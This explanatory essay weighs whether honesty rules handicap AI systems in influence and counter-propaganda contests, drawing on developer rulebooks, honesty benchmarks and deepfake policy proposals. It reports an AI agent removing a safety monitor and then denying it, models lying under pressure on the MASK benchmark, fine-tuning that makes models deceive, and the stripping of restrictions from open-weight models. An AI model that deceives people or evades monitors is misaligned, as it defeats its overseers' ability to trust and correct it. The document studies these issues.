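# Whether ethically constrained AI systems lose to unconstrained ones in information contests

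## What the contest is and which rules bind the AI

An influence operation is an organised attempt, usually by a state or its contractors, to shift what a target public believes or does, often with the source hidden. Counter-propaganda is work by a government or its allies to expose, answer or pre-empt an opponent's propaganda. Both consist largely of writing and talking, which language models now do cheaply. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text and hold conversations. Only some of these models operate under rules against lying, posing as a human or manipulating people. People disagree about whether such rules weaken the side that follows them.

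A case from Australia illustrates the contest. On 13 April 2024 a man killed six people with a knife at the Bondi Junction shopping mall in Sydney before a police inspector shot him dead. In a paper for NATO's science organisation, van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) reconstructed what happened online. Accounts on the social network X posted blurry photographs of the attacker and named an uninvolved university student as the killer, calling him a "radical Jew". Preliminary forensic work tied one of these accounts to a wider influence operation. It was a burner account, a disposable identity used to plant a story for larger accounts to amplify. A pro-Putin influencer in Sydney posted a screenshot of the student's LinkedIn page, and some posts falsely cited police sources. The television news outlet 7 News then amplified the falsehood, and later blamed human error. The student's father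 denied the story on X. The student's name was mentioned 72,000 times, often by people trying to debunk the accusation, and the abuse lasted roughly 14 hours.

People can do all of this by hand, and van Diggelen and colleagues wrote that AI had yet to revolutionise the field. They worried about what happens once each side is a team of humans and AI. An attacker could then have a model write simultaneously for hundreds of covert personas, which are fake people, outlets or institutes that hide who is speaking. A defender could have a model watch for the story, draft the police correction in a dozen languages, or answer people who ask a chatbot whether the student did it.

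The attacker can also choose a model that nobody supervises. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it on their own machines and train its restrictions away, so its developer cannot enforce rules on its use. Without those restrictions, the model is an unconstrained system, which can use any tactic. In a constrained system, the developer or the user has forbidden some tactics, and it matters which ones.

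In van Diggelen and colleagues' model, the attacker can only post, repost and like, while the defender can also remove accounts, press platforms to change their design and push for new laws. These extra powers are a defensive asymmetry, a feature of the contest that makes a task easier or more effective for the defender than for the attacker. But people whose posts disappear feel censored, and they are the same people the defender means to protect.

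### Six rules that go under the name of ethics

Discussions of "ethical AI" in this setting tend to treat at least six rules as one, though the rules prohibit different tactics and different bodies impose them.

| Rule | What it would have barred at Bondi Junction | Who usually imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No false statements | The claim that police had confirmed the attacker was Jewish | The developer, through training; a government, for its own communicators |
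| No misleading by true statements | The student's real LinkedIn page, posted as if it were evidence | The developer |
| No hidden identity | Burner accounts that conceal who runs them | The developer, the platform and, in some places, the law |
| No exploiting of psychological weakness | Posts that worked on horror at the stabbing of a baby and on old prejudice against Jews | The developer; in the European Union, also the law |
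| Refusal of whole tasks | Any help with drafting the accusation, however worded | The developer |
| Human review before release | Any post or reply that no person had checked | The government or organisation that uses the AI |

A truth constraint is an instruction, or training, that limits a model to claims it judges to be accurate. Those claims can still be false. A model that had read the 7 News report could have repeated the student's name without breaking the constraint. The constraint also allows paltering, which is misleading people with statements that are each true. The LinkedIn screenshot was genuine, and the harm came entirely from where people put it. Hidden identity is a separate problem, because a covert persona can post only facts and still deceive its readers about who is talking to them and why.

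Laws cover only part of the contest. Since 2019, California has forbidden the use of a bot that hides its artificial identity to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote. The European Union's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A foreign intelligence service will ignore both laws. The AI Act may not apply to a European defence ministry, in which case the only limits are the ministry's own orders and whatever restrictions the developer has built into the model. Governments do not always accept the developer's restrictions, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

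### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about honesty

In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution, the document it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Anthropic asks that Claude basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, even with white lies. The rule also covers paltering, which means creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may take on a persona with a different name if a business asks for one, but it may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. It may change people's minds through evidence, argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. On contested political questions, Claude should by default be balanced and keep its own opinions to itself.

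These provisions apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. A persuasive essay that a user requests is not a lie under the constitution, even if Claude endorses none of it. Whether Claude should write the essay depends on the harm it could do, which the constitution addresses elsewhere.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 revision, which groups the guidance under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A change in August, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. Chatbots routinely face such premises during an influence operation. A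 user who asks why the student attacked the mall has already accepted the false story, and an answer that goes along with the question spreads it.

Much depends on how firmly each rule holds. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority:

- Root rules, which no instruction can override.
- System rules, which only OpenAI can change.
- Developer instructions, from the businesses that build on the model.
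- User instructions.
- Guidelines, which can give way to context alone.

The October 2026 edition has the same five levels, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the rule "Do not lie" was at user level in the February 2025 edition. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the hierarchy was fundamentally unchanged and that user-level principles could still be explicitly overridden. If the rule is still at user level, OpenAI's truth constraint is weaker than Anthropic's, because a customer can lift the ban on lying by explicitly ordering the model to say something false, though other rules may still block the request.

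By default the model should approach questions objectively, but Newsroom America reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model should not infer such a request from what it thinks people want to hear. OpenAI sets a slightly stricter limit on itself in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it commits never to use system messages, the instructions that the company itself inserts, to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

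Political manipulation falls under a much stricter rule. In its 2025 red lines, which are meant to hold in every deployment, OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines did not change in 2026. The wording mentions manipulation, targeting and scale, but not falsity. The red line alone does not settle whether it would be manipulation for a government to send a million tailored and entirely accurate messages to voters abroad.

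Refusal rules can also restrict defenders. Under the 2025 Spec, a model must decline to write a recruitment pamphlet for the terrorist group ISIS, but it may quote extremist propaganda to explain it. It may also translate, summarise or classify extremist text that the user supplies, which is most of what an analyst needs. It may not produce new forbidden material, even for research. A counter-propaganda office can therefore use the model to translate a captured leaflet, but not to write a hundred imitations for training a detector.

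The rules that bind the model therefore depend on how a ministry uses it. If the model talks to citizens as a chatbot, the honesty provisions apply directly. If it writes text that the ministry publishes under its own name, the provisions on harm and manipulation are the main constraints.

### What it means to lose, and what a rule costs

A claim that one side "lost" the Bondi Junction case has to name the outcome, because the results differ by measure. The attackers did very well on reach, meaning how many people a story gets to, although the count of 72,000 mentions includes the debunkers, who also spread the student's name. Sharing is a different measure from belief, because people pass on things they doubt and keep quiet about things they believe, and nobody measured how many Australians believed the accusation, or for how long. Trust suffered in an odd way, as some accounts that had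 spread the lie took down their posts and apologised for "trusting the mainstream media". The outcry also affected political behaviour, leading both main parties to support the government's proposed misinformation law. That seems to favour the defenders, but van Diggelen and colleagues point out that attackers may gain from the backlash if the public sees such a law as a threat to its freedoms.

For belief, researchers commonly report a persuasion effect, the average change in belief or attitude that a message or conversation causes, in points on a 0–100 scale. With such a measure it is possible to put a price on a rule. The cost of a rule is the effect a side achieves without it minus the effect it achieves with it, for the same aim, the same audience and the same outcome:

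*cost = effect without the rule − effect with the rule*

A negative cost means that the rule helped, for instance because the audience trusted a speaker who kept to it.

How much a truth constraint weakens a side depends on whether that side is arguing for something true or something false, so the two cases need separate calculations. A side arguing for something true loses its exaggerations, invented anecdotes and made-up statistics but keeps its evidence, while a side arguing for something false loses its central claim. Averaging the two would overstate how much honest speakers lose and understate how much liars lose.

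Suppose, with invented numbers, that a side free to use any tactic moves belief by 9 points when it argues for a true claim and by 7 when it argues for a false one. A truth constraint reduces the first effect by 1 point, to 8, and the second by 5 points, to 2. The truth advantage, which is the extra persuasive effect of arguing for a true claim instead of a false one, therefore grows from 2 points when neither side is constrained to 6 when both are.

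The case that worries governments is the one in which only the truthful side keeps the rule. It then gets 8 points against 7, and is still ahead by 1. In general:

*margin of the truthful side = truth advantage when both are free − cost of the rule to the truthful side*

So a rule can put an AI at a disadvantage without making it lose the contest. The AI loses when that disadvantage is larger than the advantage the truth provides, and if the truth provides none, any disadvantage is enough.

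This arithmetic assumes that both messages reach the same number of people. If the false story reaches twice as many, its 7 points count double and the truthful side falls behind, 8 to 14. Human review and refusals hurt the truthful side mostly by reducing its reach. If an official takes three hours to approve a correction, it is just as convincing, but fewer people will see it before they make up their minds. Many political aims, such as support for a tariff, are also neither true nor false as a whole. For those, how much the truthful side loses depends on how much the most persuasive case relies on false claims.

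### Written rules and actual behaviour

Models often break the rules they are given, although everything above assumes they follow them. OpenAI states that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the October revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

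Honesty is hard to measure because a model that says something false may simply be wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from mistakes by defining a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. For each of 1,500 examples, the researchers first gave the model a prompt that pressured it to state a falsehood, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They then asked about the same fact neutrally, three times, to establish what the model "believed", meaning the answer it gives consistently when not under pressure. A second model only recorded which version of the fact each answer asserted, and a program then checked whether the version given under pressure matched the belief. Evasions did not count as lies.

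Ten prominent models of the time lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Across 27 models, training compute was correlated with better factual accuracy and somewhat less honesty. In one kind of test, models were asked to produce disinformation aimed at other people, which is close to what an influence operation needs. But Ren and colleagues counted only explicit falsehoods, not deception by omission, so the figures measure how often models broke the rule against false statements and show very little about paltering.

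Later work has tested models against their developers' own texts. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the Model Spec 79% of the time, with lower scores on some important provisions, including avoiding political manipulation. The headline scores come from a judge model made by the same company as the model under test, so the judge may share the tested model's blind spots. SpecEval is also gentler than MASK, which probably explains why the same Claude model did well on SpecEval but lied in a quarter of cases on MASK. Developers have since replaced all of these models. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a measure of how well models follow the Spec.

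## The case that restraint is a handicap

A rule can put a model's user at a disadvantage even if the model follows it only most of the time. Military officers and scholars have warned for years that democracies face this disadvantage while their opponents do not.

Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was concerned that "an authoritarian regime, like Russia," could build AI weapons without ethical limits, Kris Osborn reported in The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Prepared for Lethal Robotic Weapons Systems Unconstrained by Ethics?* US and allied forces might then have no comparable weapons they could use, because Pentagon doctrine requires a human in decisions about lethal force. Most of this is Osborn's paraphrase. Osborn directly quotes Groen as saying that the Pentagon and its partners "actually gain tempo and speed and capability"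 by building ethics in from the start.

Groen came closer to describing a handicap at a briefing in April 2021 (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Groen said that Chinese companies' inventions reach the Chinese military without accountability or transparency, and that Beijing sees this efficiency as an advantage. By early 2025 Groen had retired and was stressing the opposite effect, telling The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A* that "information flow in a closed information society is inherently impaired". Groen argued that people cannot innovate quickly if they keep checking whether the party agrees.

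The political scientists Julia Morse and Tyler Pratt apply the warning to information. In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare* (2026), they argue that today's media environment gives authoritarian states "an asymmetric advantage over democracies". Democratic governments depend on citizens who can agree on basic facts and hold leaders to account, so confusion damages them more than it damages Russia and China, which have long controlled what their own citizens read.

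Eisenmann (2025), in *The Lawful Losers?*, makes a similar argument about cyber operations by the United States, Britain and Germany, whose laws and oversight slow their responses. Eisenmann is a junior officer in the German cyber command and wrote in a personal capacity. The consultant James Carlini goes further in International Policy Digest, asking whether the United States is weakening itself "by adhering to AI ethics no one else will follow". His argument also covers cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to influence how an opponent's leaders and public think. McGuinness, in *The West's strength might be its weakness in our AI-driven world*, quotes an unnamed Russian émigré data scientist who compares AI ethics to "unilateral nuclear disarmament".

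### The larger set of tactics

Eisenmann writes of democracies' "already limited set of lawful and ethical response options". Behind that phrase is an argument that needs only four steps:

1. The unconstrained side may use every tactic that the constrained side may use, and some others.
2. Each tactic has a certain effect on the audience.
3. Each side picks the tactic with the largest effect.
4. The unconstrained side can always copy the constrained side's choice, so it never does worse, and it does better whenever the best tactic is a forbidden one.

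In symbols, if *R* is the constrained side's set of tactics and *U* is the larger set that contains it:

*largest effect in U ≥ largest effect in R*

If this argument is right, a rule can hurt the system that follows it or make no difference, but it can't help. The argument holds when nobody reacts to the rule. An anonymous account that posts once and disappears is close to that case, because its readers know nothing about what its owner is allowed to do.

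The argument that restraint is a handicap can fail when the audience knows who follows a rule against fabrication, because the same statement then has a different effect depending on who makes it. Suppose a government has genuine satellite images of an army massing on a border that would move belief by 8 points, while the best available fabrication would move it by 9. If the audience does not react to the rule, the freedom to fabricate is worth 1 point. But if the audience learns that this government fabricates images when it suits, and discounts everything it publishes by a third, the fabrication moves belief by 6 points and the genuine images by about 5. A government known to follow the rule still gets 8 points from the genuine images, so the rule gives it a 2-point advantage.

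Step 1 is false for any tactic that relies on a reputation for never lying, because an unconstrained government can't gain that reputation just by choosing to tell the truth on a given day.

A government could try to get both benefits by lying in secret while seeming to keep the rule. With the same numbers, it gains 1 point on each message until someone exposes it, then loses 2 points on each message for as long as people remember. It therefore comes out ahead only if it sends more than twice as many messages before exposure as it sends while discredited. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, expect most government deepfakes (fake images, recordings or videos made with AI) to be exposed. News organisations have teams that look for them, later detection tools may catch what today's tools miss, and an agency proud of its work may leak the story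 itself. They write that "a lie told today might forever tarnish the integrity of the liar," but they don't measure how long the damage lasts. Exposure also lets a dictator dismiss real evidence of a crime as another American fake.

Step 1 also fails if the unconstrained side has restrictions of its own. Fergus Hanson of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told McGuinness about a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Chinese users and then said its dream was to move to America. Hanson doubted that Beijing would be comfortable with "unfettered AI". A propaganda model that may lie but may not criticise the party cannot win a sceptical reader's trust by admitting a real fault, as a democracy's model can.

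Reactions can also make a rule a greater handicap. Eisenmann explains that NATO avoids stating exactly which cyberattacks would trigger a collective response, so that adversaries cannot plan around the threshold. Opponents can plan around a published AI rule. If they know that a ministry's AI may post nothing without an official's approval, they can release their story on a Saturday night. The larger-set argument therefore cannot establish whether a rule helps or hurts overall, because that depends on how much trust the rule earns from the audience and how well opponents exploit it.

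### Lies are cheaper to make than to refute

*Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes how US intelligence forged letters from the East German trade ministry during the Cold War and sent them to several of the ministry's customers around the world. The letters said that East Germany could not accept more orders because of economic problems, and that the trade was not producing enough propaganda value. The East Germans denounced the forgery, but because they did not know who had received it, they had to write to all their customers. This damaged their prestige and confused many people who had never seen a forged letter.

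The forger in this case wrote one text and chose its readers, while the victim had to notice the forgery, establish what was true, reach everyone who might have read the forgery, and repeat the false claim in order to deny it. Establishing the truth was easy for a ministry that knew its own order book, but it is often the slowest step. Morse and Pratt describe the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, when false claims of invasion spread so fast that government agencies began posting fact checks on X. Indian television channels reported that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, and AI models often invented events when people asked them to check the news. AI makes it easier to write and translate a rebuttal, but somebody still has to find out what happened.

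A lie may also need to last only a short time. When unmarked soldiers seized government buildings in Crimea in 2014, Russia insisted that they were "local self-defense units". Morse and Pratt argue that the denial created several weeks of uncertainty, during which Russian forces took the regional parliament and held a referendum. Russia then switched to arguments about self-determination. Fifty-eight countries abstained on the UN resolution affirming Ukraine's territorial integrity. Some probably had other reasons, such as trade with Russia, so the abstentions are weaker evidence for the lie's value than the weeks of uncertainty.

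Refuting a lie is a real burden, and a defender that allows itself to lie does not escape it. Lying does not help it find out which customers received a false letter, for example. A false rebuttal can even add to the work. *Government Use Of Deepfakes* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, 2024) describes a scenario in which criminals crash a company's shares with a fake video of its owner, and a government considers responding with a fake video of a known critic praising the company. A former senior White House official pointed out that the critic would "immediately jump up and deny" it. Freedom to lie does, however, let the defender attack in turn and burden the opponent with lies to refute.

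### Invented supporters

Covert personas exploit the fact that people judge what others around them think partly by counting voices. The count is informative only if the voices are independent. Suppose a reader multiplies the odds that most of the town opposes sending aid abroad by 1.1 for each commenter who opposes it. Fifty independent commenters would multiply the odds by 1.1^50, or about 117. If one operator runs all fifty accounts, they should count as one voice and multiply the odds by only 1.1.

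Byman and colleagues describe how a false claim can win acceptance because it seems to be everywhere. Fake personas can create that impression while posting only facts, so the relevant rule is the one against hiding identity. A government that follows it can speak only as one source, under its own name, and must find real supporters who are willing to speak, which takes time.

Reputation also protects honest speakers least here, because a new persona has no record to lose and exposing it does not discredit the next one. Readers who learn that such accounts are common may discount every stranger, including the fifty real residents who favour the aid.

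### Competition against those who keep the rule

The last argument is that competition can drive out restrained contestants. Suppose two contractors bid to run a ministry's campaigns, and one refuses to create covert personas. If the ministry pays for reach and personas increase reach, the scrupulous contractor earns less, loses the next contract and eventually closes or changes its policy. This can happen even if nobody at the ministry prefers deception, as long as they reward results without asking how the contractor got them.

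AI developers face similar pressure from customers who want fewer limits. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a very public conflict over where to draw the lines on autonomous weapons. A company that keeps its limits risks losing the customer to a competitor.

The argument holds only if following the rule puts a competitor at a disadvantage, which the larger-set argument does not guarantee. It also applies better to contractors and AI agents, which a customer can replace within weeks, than to states, which do not go bankrupt when they lose an argument online. Customers can also reverse the pressure. For example, a ministry that audits its contractors and cancels contracts over fake accounts removes the deceptive ones instead. Experiments in which AI agents compete for repeated rewards can show whether dishonesty spreads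 under particular payment rules, but not which rules governments will write.

### Dropping the rules or licensing exceptions

Few people who describe the handicap propose abolishing the rules. Eisenmann wants democracies to strengthen their defences, promote international norms and keep military retaliation available under agreed legal frameworks. Morse and Pratt call for more spending on information resilience and on international organisations, which they found effective at countering governments' denials. James Paterson, an Australian senator, told McGuinness that autocrats see openness as weakness, but that "we should not change ourselves in order to defeat our opponents".

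Calls to go on the offensive are more common, and many of the measures they propose do not require lying. ISD's *No time to lose* argues that democracies may need offensive capabilities in the domains where authoritarian states attack them. The Cipher Brief's *Information is the most important tool in the new war for truth* contains a call to "take the fight to them" by breaking the regimes' information monopoly at home, which accurate news could do. In *Offensive Cyber Operations and Combat Effectiveness After Ukraine*, Soesanto and Gajos (2025) recommend a "responsibly irresponsible" approach to cyber operations. Carlini comes closest to dropping the rules, rejecting any limits on AI in conflict that opponents have not accepted, but does not abandon ethics altogether.

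*The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a narrower alternative, in which the state forbids itself deepfakes by default and reviews requests for exceptions. Its model is the US procedure for handling secret software flaws. An agency that finds a flaw must report it, and within one business day a secretariat alerts ten agencies. They discuss whether to exploit the flaw or tell the manufacturer, vote if they cannot agree, and can appeal to the National Security Council. Under the deepfake version, an agency would submit its planned fake for review before using it. If the military wanted to release a fake video of Putin boasting about fooling Russians, other departments could object that it would discredit genuine footage of Russian atrocities released later.

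The 2024 report added detail, drawing on interviews with six senior figures from government, the armed forces, industry and a think tank. Byman and the co-authors proposed a commission run by the White House, with members from Defense, Justice, State, Treasury and the intelligence director's office. A representative of civil society with a security clearance might join them to speak for the public. The commission would weigh:

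- whether the fake would work, and whether an honest method could do the same job;
- who would see it and who might come to harm;
- whether it would be lawful;
- whom it would portray and for what purpose;
- how likely others were to trace it back.

The president would have to approve every use, at least initially, although in an ongoing conflict the defense secretary might do so.

The interviewees largely accepted using deepfakes to counter an immediate threat, to retaliate, or, if the fakes were clearly labelled, to teach people about them, though they disagreed about details. A technology executive wanted a "no-first-use policy" but would "flood the internet" once an opponent had used deepfakes. Byman and colleagues had rejected such retaliation the year before in the case of propaganda, because "fighting fire with fire will burn democratic societies far more".

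The main objection to licensing a government to use deepfakes is that they will reach its own citizens. All six interviewees agreed that a government should not use deepfakes to influence its own population, but a retired US officer said of keeping a fake within its intended audience, "You can't control it." Making the fake in a foreign language gives little protection, because anyone can add subtitles. Byman and colleagues give the example of a video that falsely shows a dictator persecuting a minority. Members of that minority living in the United States would fear for their relatives and might lobby Congress because of their own government's lie. If the truth came out, people might also trust the government less when it recommended a vaccine.

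The obvious safeguard is to show the deception to very few people. Byman and his co-authors consider a fake recording of two senior Russian security officials discussing treason, leaked only to Putin. Small Wars Journal's *The Ethical Imperative of Information* (2025) similarly permits deceiving enemy decision-makers in military operations, but not civilian populations. Permission to deceive only such narrow audiences would do little to offset a handicap in the contest for public belief, because influence operations target the large audiences it excludes. Case-by-case presidential approval is also more practical for a single video than for thousands of AI-written replies a day.

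Making the licence public creates a further difficulty. Byman and his co-authors want a publicly described process, even if individual cases stay classified. Once a government announces that it may approve fakes, audiences have a reason to discount its genuine evidence, and trust could fall before the president has approved anything. The loss would be smaller among people who already assume the government uses fakes, as some audiences in Central Asia and the Middle East may have done since reports in 2022 that the US military had run fake accounts aimed at those regions.

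## The case that restraint costs little or pays

The opposing case starts from the same fear of losing an audience's trust, but concludes more simply that a government and its AI should not lie at all. Its classic statement comes from Edward R. Murrow, the broadcaster who ran the United States Information Agency (USIA), which explained American policy to foreign publics during the Cold War. Murrow, whom Cull (2015) quotes at the head of *Inventing Truth*, told Congress in May 1963 that American traditions and ethics required truthfulness, but that "the most important reason is that truth is the best propaganda". He reasoned that propaganda persuades only if people believe it, and that they believe it only if they find the speaker credible, which requires the speaker to tell the truth.

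The appeal to American ethics is a moral reason, which would hold even if lying always won. The claim that truth persuades best is empirical, so evidence could refute it. Murrow emphasized the empirical claim, which suited the agency's job. Two months earlier, he had testified that USIA's "sole purpose" was to further American foreign policy, according to the notes to Plesent's *Memorandum From the General Counsel of the United States Information Agency* (1963).

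The last step in the chain is the weakest, because speakers lose no credibility when their lies go undiscovered or their identity stays hidden. USIA ran covert programmes, which Tufts University's *Murrow at United States Information Agency (USIA), 1961-1964* describes as more believable abroad because audiences did not connect them with the US government. Murrow had promised to show the country "warts and all", but USIA's open coverage of civil rights protests played down the violence and played up federal protection of Black citizens, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Ed Murrow's Illusion* reports from Cull's research. If each statement was true, this was paltering, which means misleading people with facts, and Murrow's truth constraint was looser, and probably easier to keep, than a rule that also forbids paltering.

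*How democracies can win an information contest without undercutting their values*, by Jessica Brandt, who later directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, makes one of the fullest modern versions of the case. In late 2020 Facebook revealed that French and Russian trolls had been sparring in several African countries. The French accounts posed as locals and answered Russian criticism of French policy. Brandt argues that France should have exposed the Russian accounts publicly and helped the African governments build their defences. She rejects false or misleading covert messages and fake personas, but supports sanctions and some cyber operations, such as the one that reportedly took a Russian troll farm offline before the 2018 US midterms.

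### Evidence that survives checking

A true claim usually leaves traces that nobody had to plan, such as witnesses, records and photographs from different angles. Suppose an undecided reader makes three independent checks, and each one doubles the odds in favour of the truth. The reader ends at 8 to 1 in favour of a true claim and 8 to 1 against a false one. A liar has to forge all three sources or hope that the reader does not check them.

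Giving up lies may also rule out less of a campaign's activity than people assume. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in Taiwan and India, found many cases in which people used AI to shape opinion without deceiving anyone. It argues that a focus on deepfakes leads defenders to overlook these uses. However, common tactics are not necessarily the most effective, so the interviews cannot show how much effectiveness a campaign loses by giving up lies.

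Those who see restraint as a handicap can answer that most readers never make the three checks, and that a lie can spread before there is anything to check it against. In October 2026, a probably AI-generated video accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct and drew more than 850,000 views in its first day. Brandt describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* how Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation almost 24 hours after the video appeared. Brandt had also conceded in the earlier article that debunking only partly works, and therefore wants democracies to focus on publicising autocrats' corruption and repression instead of on rebuttals.

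### Being believed in an emergency

During the attacks on Iran in June 2025, some Iranians did not believe that American and Israeli strikes were killing civilians until they saw the consequences themselves. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, explain that after decades of official lies, these people assumed the government was exaggerating or inventing the death toll. Iranians also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, partly because of Israel's own record. The warnings were often vague or came in the middle of the night.

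The Iranian case illustrates how a record of lying can hurt the liar. It is weaker evidence that a record of honesty helps, because people who have learned to suspect everyone may disbelieve honest speakers too. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Accounts on Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled, and he spent hours arguing that he was real.

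A deceiver can also exploit someone else's reputation. *Camouflaged propaganda*, an online survey experiment, examined political advertisements that governments and others disguise as news stories in independent outlets. Trust in the outlet fell when readers detected the advertisement, which suggests that the outlet bears part of the penalty for the deception.

### What exposure costs an open society

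Brandt argues that Russia and China can lie with relative impunity because their political systems hardly restrain official lying. Citizens of a democracy who discover that their government deceives people abroad may stop believing what it tells them at home. The government may also lose prestige, and with it some of its influence over other countries.

The usual example is a secret US military campaign that began in 2020 and used fake accounts in the Philippines to spread doubt about Chinese COVID-19 vaccines. Reuters exposed it in June 2024. The Philippine Senate's foreign relations committee opened a hearing, and Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* reports that within two weeks the Pentagon had admitted to "some missteps". The historian John Lisle predicts in Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered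 Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* that the campaign's "legacy will be to make Americans distrust the government". His opinion article does not measure the lost trust, and it acknowledges that trust in American institutions was already falling steeply.

A defender of such campaigns could reply that this one stayed hidden for years, but a better reply is that a democracy is at a disadvantage because exposure hurts it more. Suppose a lie gains either government 5 points and has an even chance of being exposed, in which case the democracy would lose 12 points and the autocracy 2. On average, the democracy loses 1 point by lying (5 − 6), while the autocracy gains 4 (5 − 1). The democracy does better by refraining, but still ends up 4 points behind on average. The risk of exposure is therefore a reason for an open society to keep its rules, but not evidence that it competes on equal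 terms.

### Damage to the defender's own society

Even a lie that nobody traces to its author can add to a general sense that nothing is reliable. Brandt, like Morse and Pratt, believes this sense harms democracies more than their rivals. The journalist Maria Ressa told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that without facts there is no truth, and "without truth, you can't have trust" (Policy Options, 2025). In *America Has Entered a New Age of Propaganda*, So (2026) reports that the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Assaf Sharon warn of a future in which people cannot tell truth from falsehood. If Russia wants Europeans to doubt everything they read, a European ministry that floods the internet with its own fakes helps Russia.

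One more deceiver may add very little doubt where there are already many, though this is an empirical question. Supporters of answering in kind can also argue that retaliation would reduce the total number of lies. The Lowy Institute's *Should democracies ever lie* considers whether Australia could deter a Chinese campaign by threatening to stir up discontent inside China over COVID restrictions. It rejects the idea because such a threat would legitimise disinformation and suggest that Australia does not hold public discourse sacrosanct.

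Part of the objection is moral. The French accounts deceived African citizens who had no quarrel with France or Russia, which was wrong however well the accounts worked. In *Against fighting fire with fire* (2022), the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz likewise rejects disinformation campaigns by democracies, even ones "more skillful, more nimble, and better funded" than past efforts.

A covert persona that posts only facts is a harder case. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* judges operations by the openness of their origin, the quality of their content and what they ask people to do, and requires them to be acceptable on all three. Accurate news from a fake local newspaper would fail on openness. Lowy Institute's *Should liberal democracies ever tell lies?* raises a difficulty for this position. If hiding the speaker is as bad as lying, it is unclear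 how a democracy could justify any covert action, yet most democracies accept some.

### A deceptive model and its owner

An agency that trains a model to deceive an enemy may also rely on that model to report how the campaign is going, and the training might make it dishonest with the agency too. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect by fine-tuning small open-weight models (training them further) on a narrow set of examples, some of which contained insecure code, wrong mathematics or mistaken medical advice. They then measured the models' honesty with parts of MASK, the test of lying under pressure.

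A Llama model trained on correct medical advice scored 55.1 for honesty when asked to provide facts, while the same model trained on mistaken advice scored 38.0. Adding bad medical answers equal to 1% of an ordinary training set lowered a Qwen model's honesty score by 25% from its original level, but lowered Llama's by only 8%. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics did not drop noticeably even at higher proportions of bad answers, so an owner who checked only the model's competence would have missed the drop in honesty.

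The results were uneven. On a second test, which checks for conflicts between a model's beliefs, reasoning and final answer, Llama deceived in 21% of cases after training with 5% bad data and in 26% after training with none. The experiments also used plain errors as training data, whereas an agency would try to train a model to lie to an enemy while reporting truthfully to its owner.

The agency has other ways to reduce the risk. It could instruct the model to write deceptive posts instead of training it to, or use a separate model for reporting. It could also clean its data, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found reduces the dishonesty but does not eliminate it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is bolder, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that AI systems pursue the objectives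 their owners intend. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank that quotes the strategy, agrees that speed is urgent but expects alignment to become more important.

Separating the models would not prevent every unwanted deception. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* considers AI agents that protect computer networks by deceiving attackers. Such an agent could learn on its own that posing as an organisation protected by the laws of war helps. Its owner might then face a legal problem even if the agent reported everything honestly.

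### Rights and thin evidence of harm

Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025), in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, raise another objection. They argue that governments are planning to use monitoring, takedowns and automated replies on their own public's online conversations without good evidence of the harm these measures are meant to prevent. European human rights law allows a state to restrict speech only when this is necessary for a legitimate aim, and the fact that a statement is false is not enough by itself.

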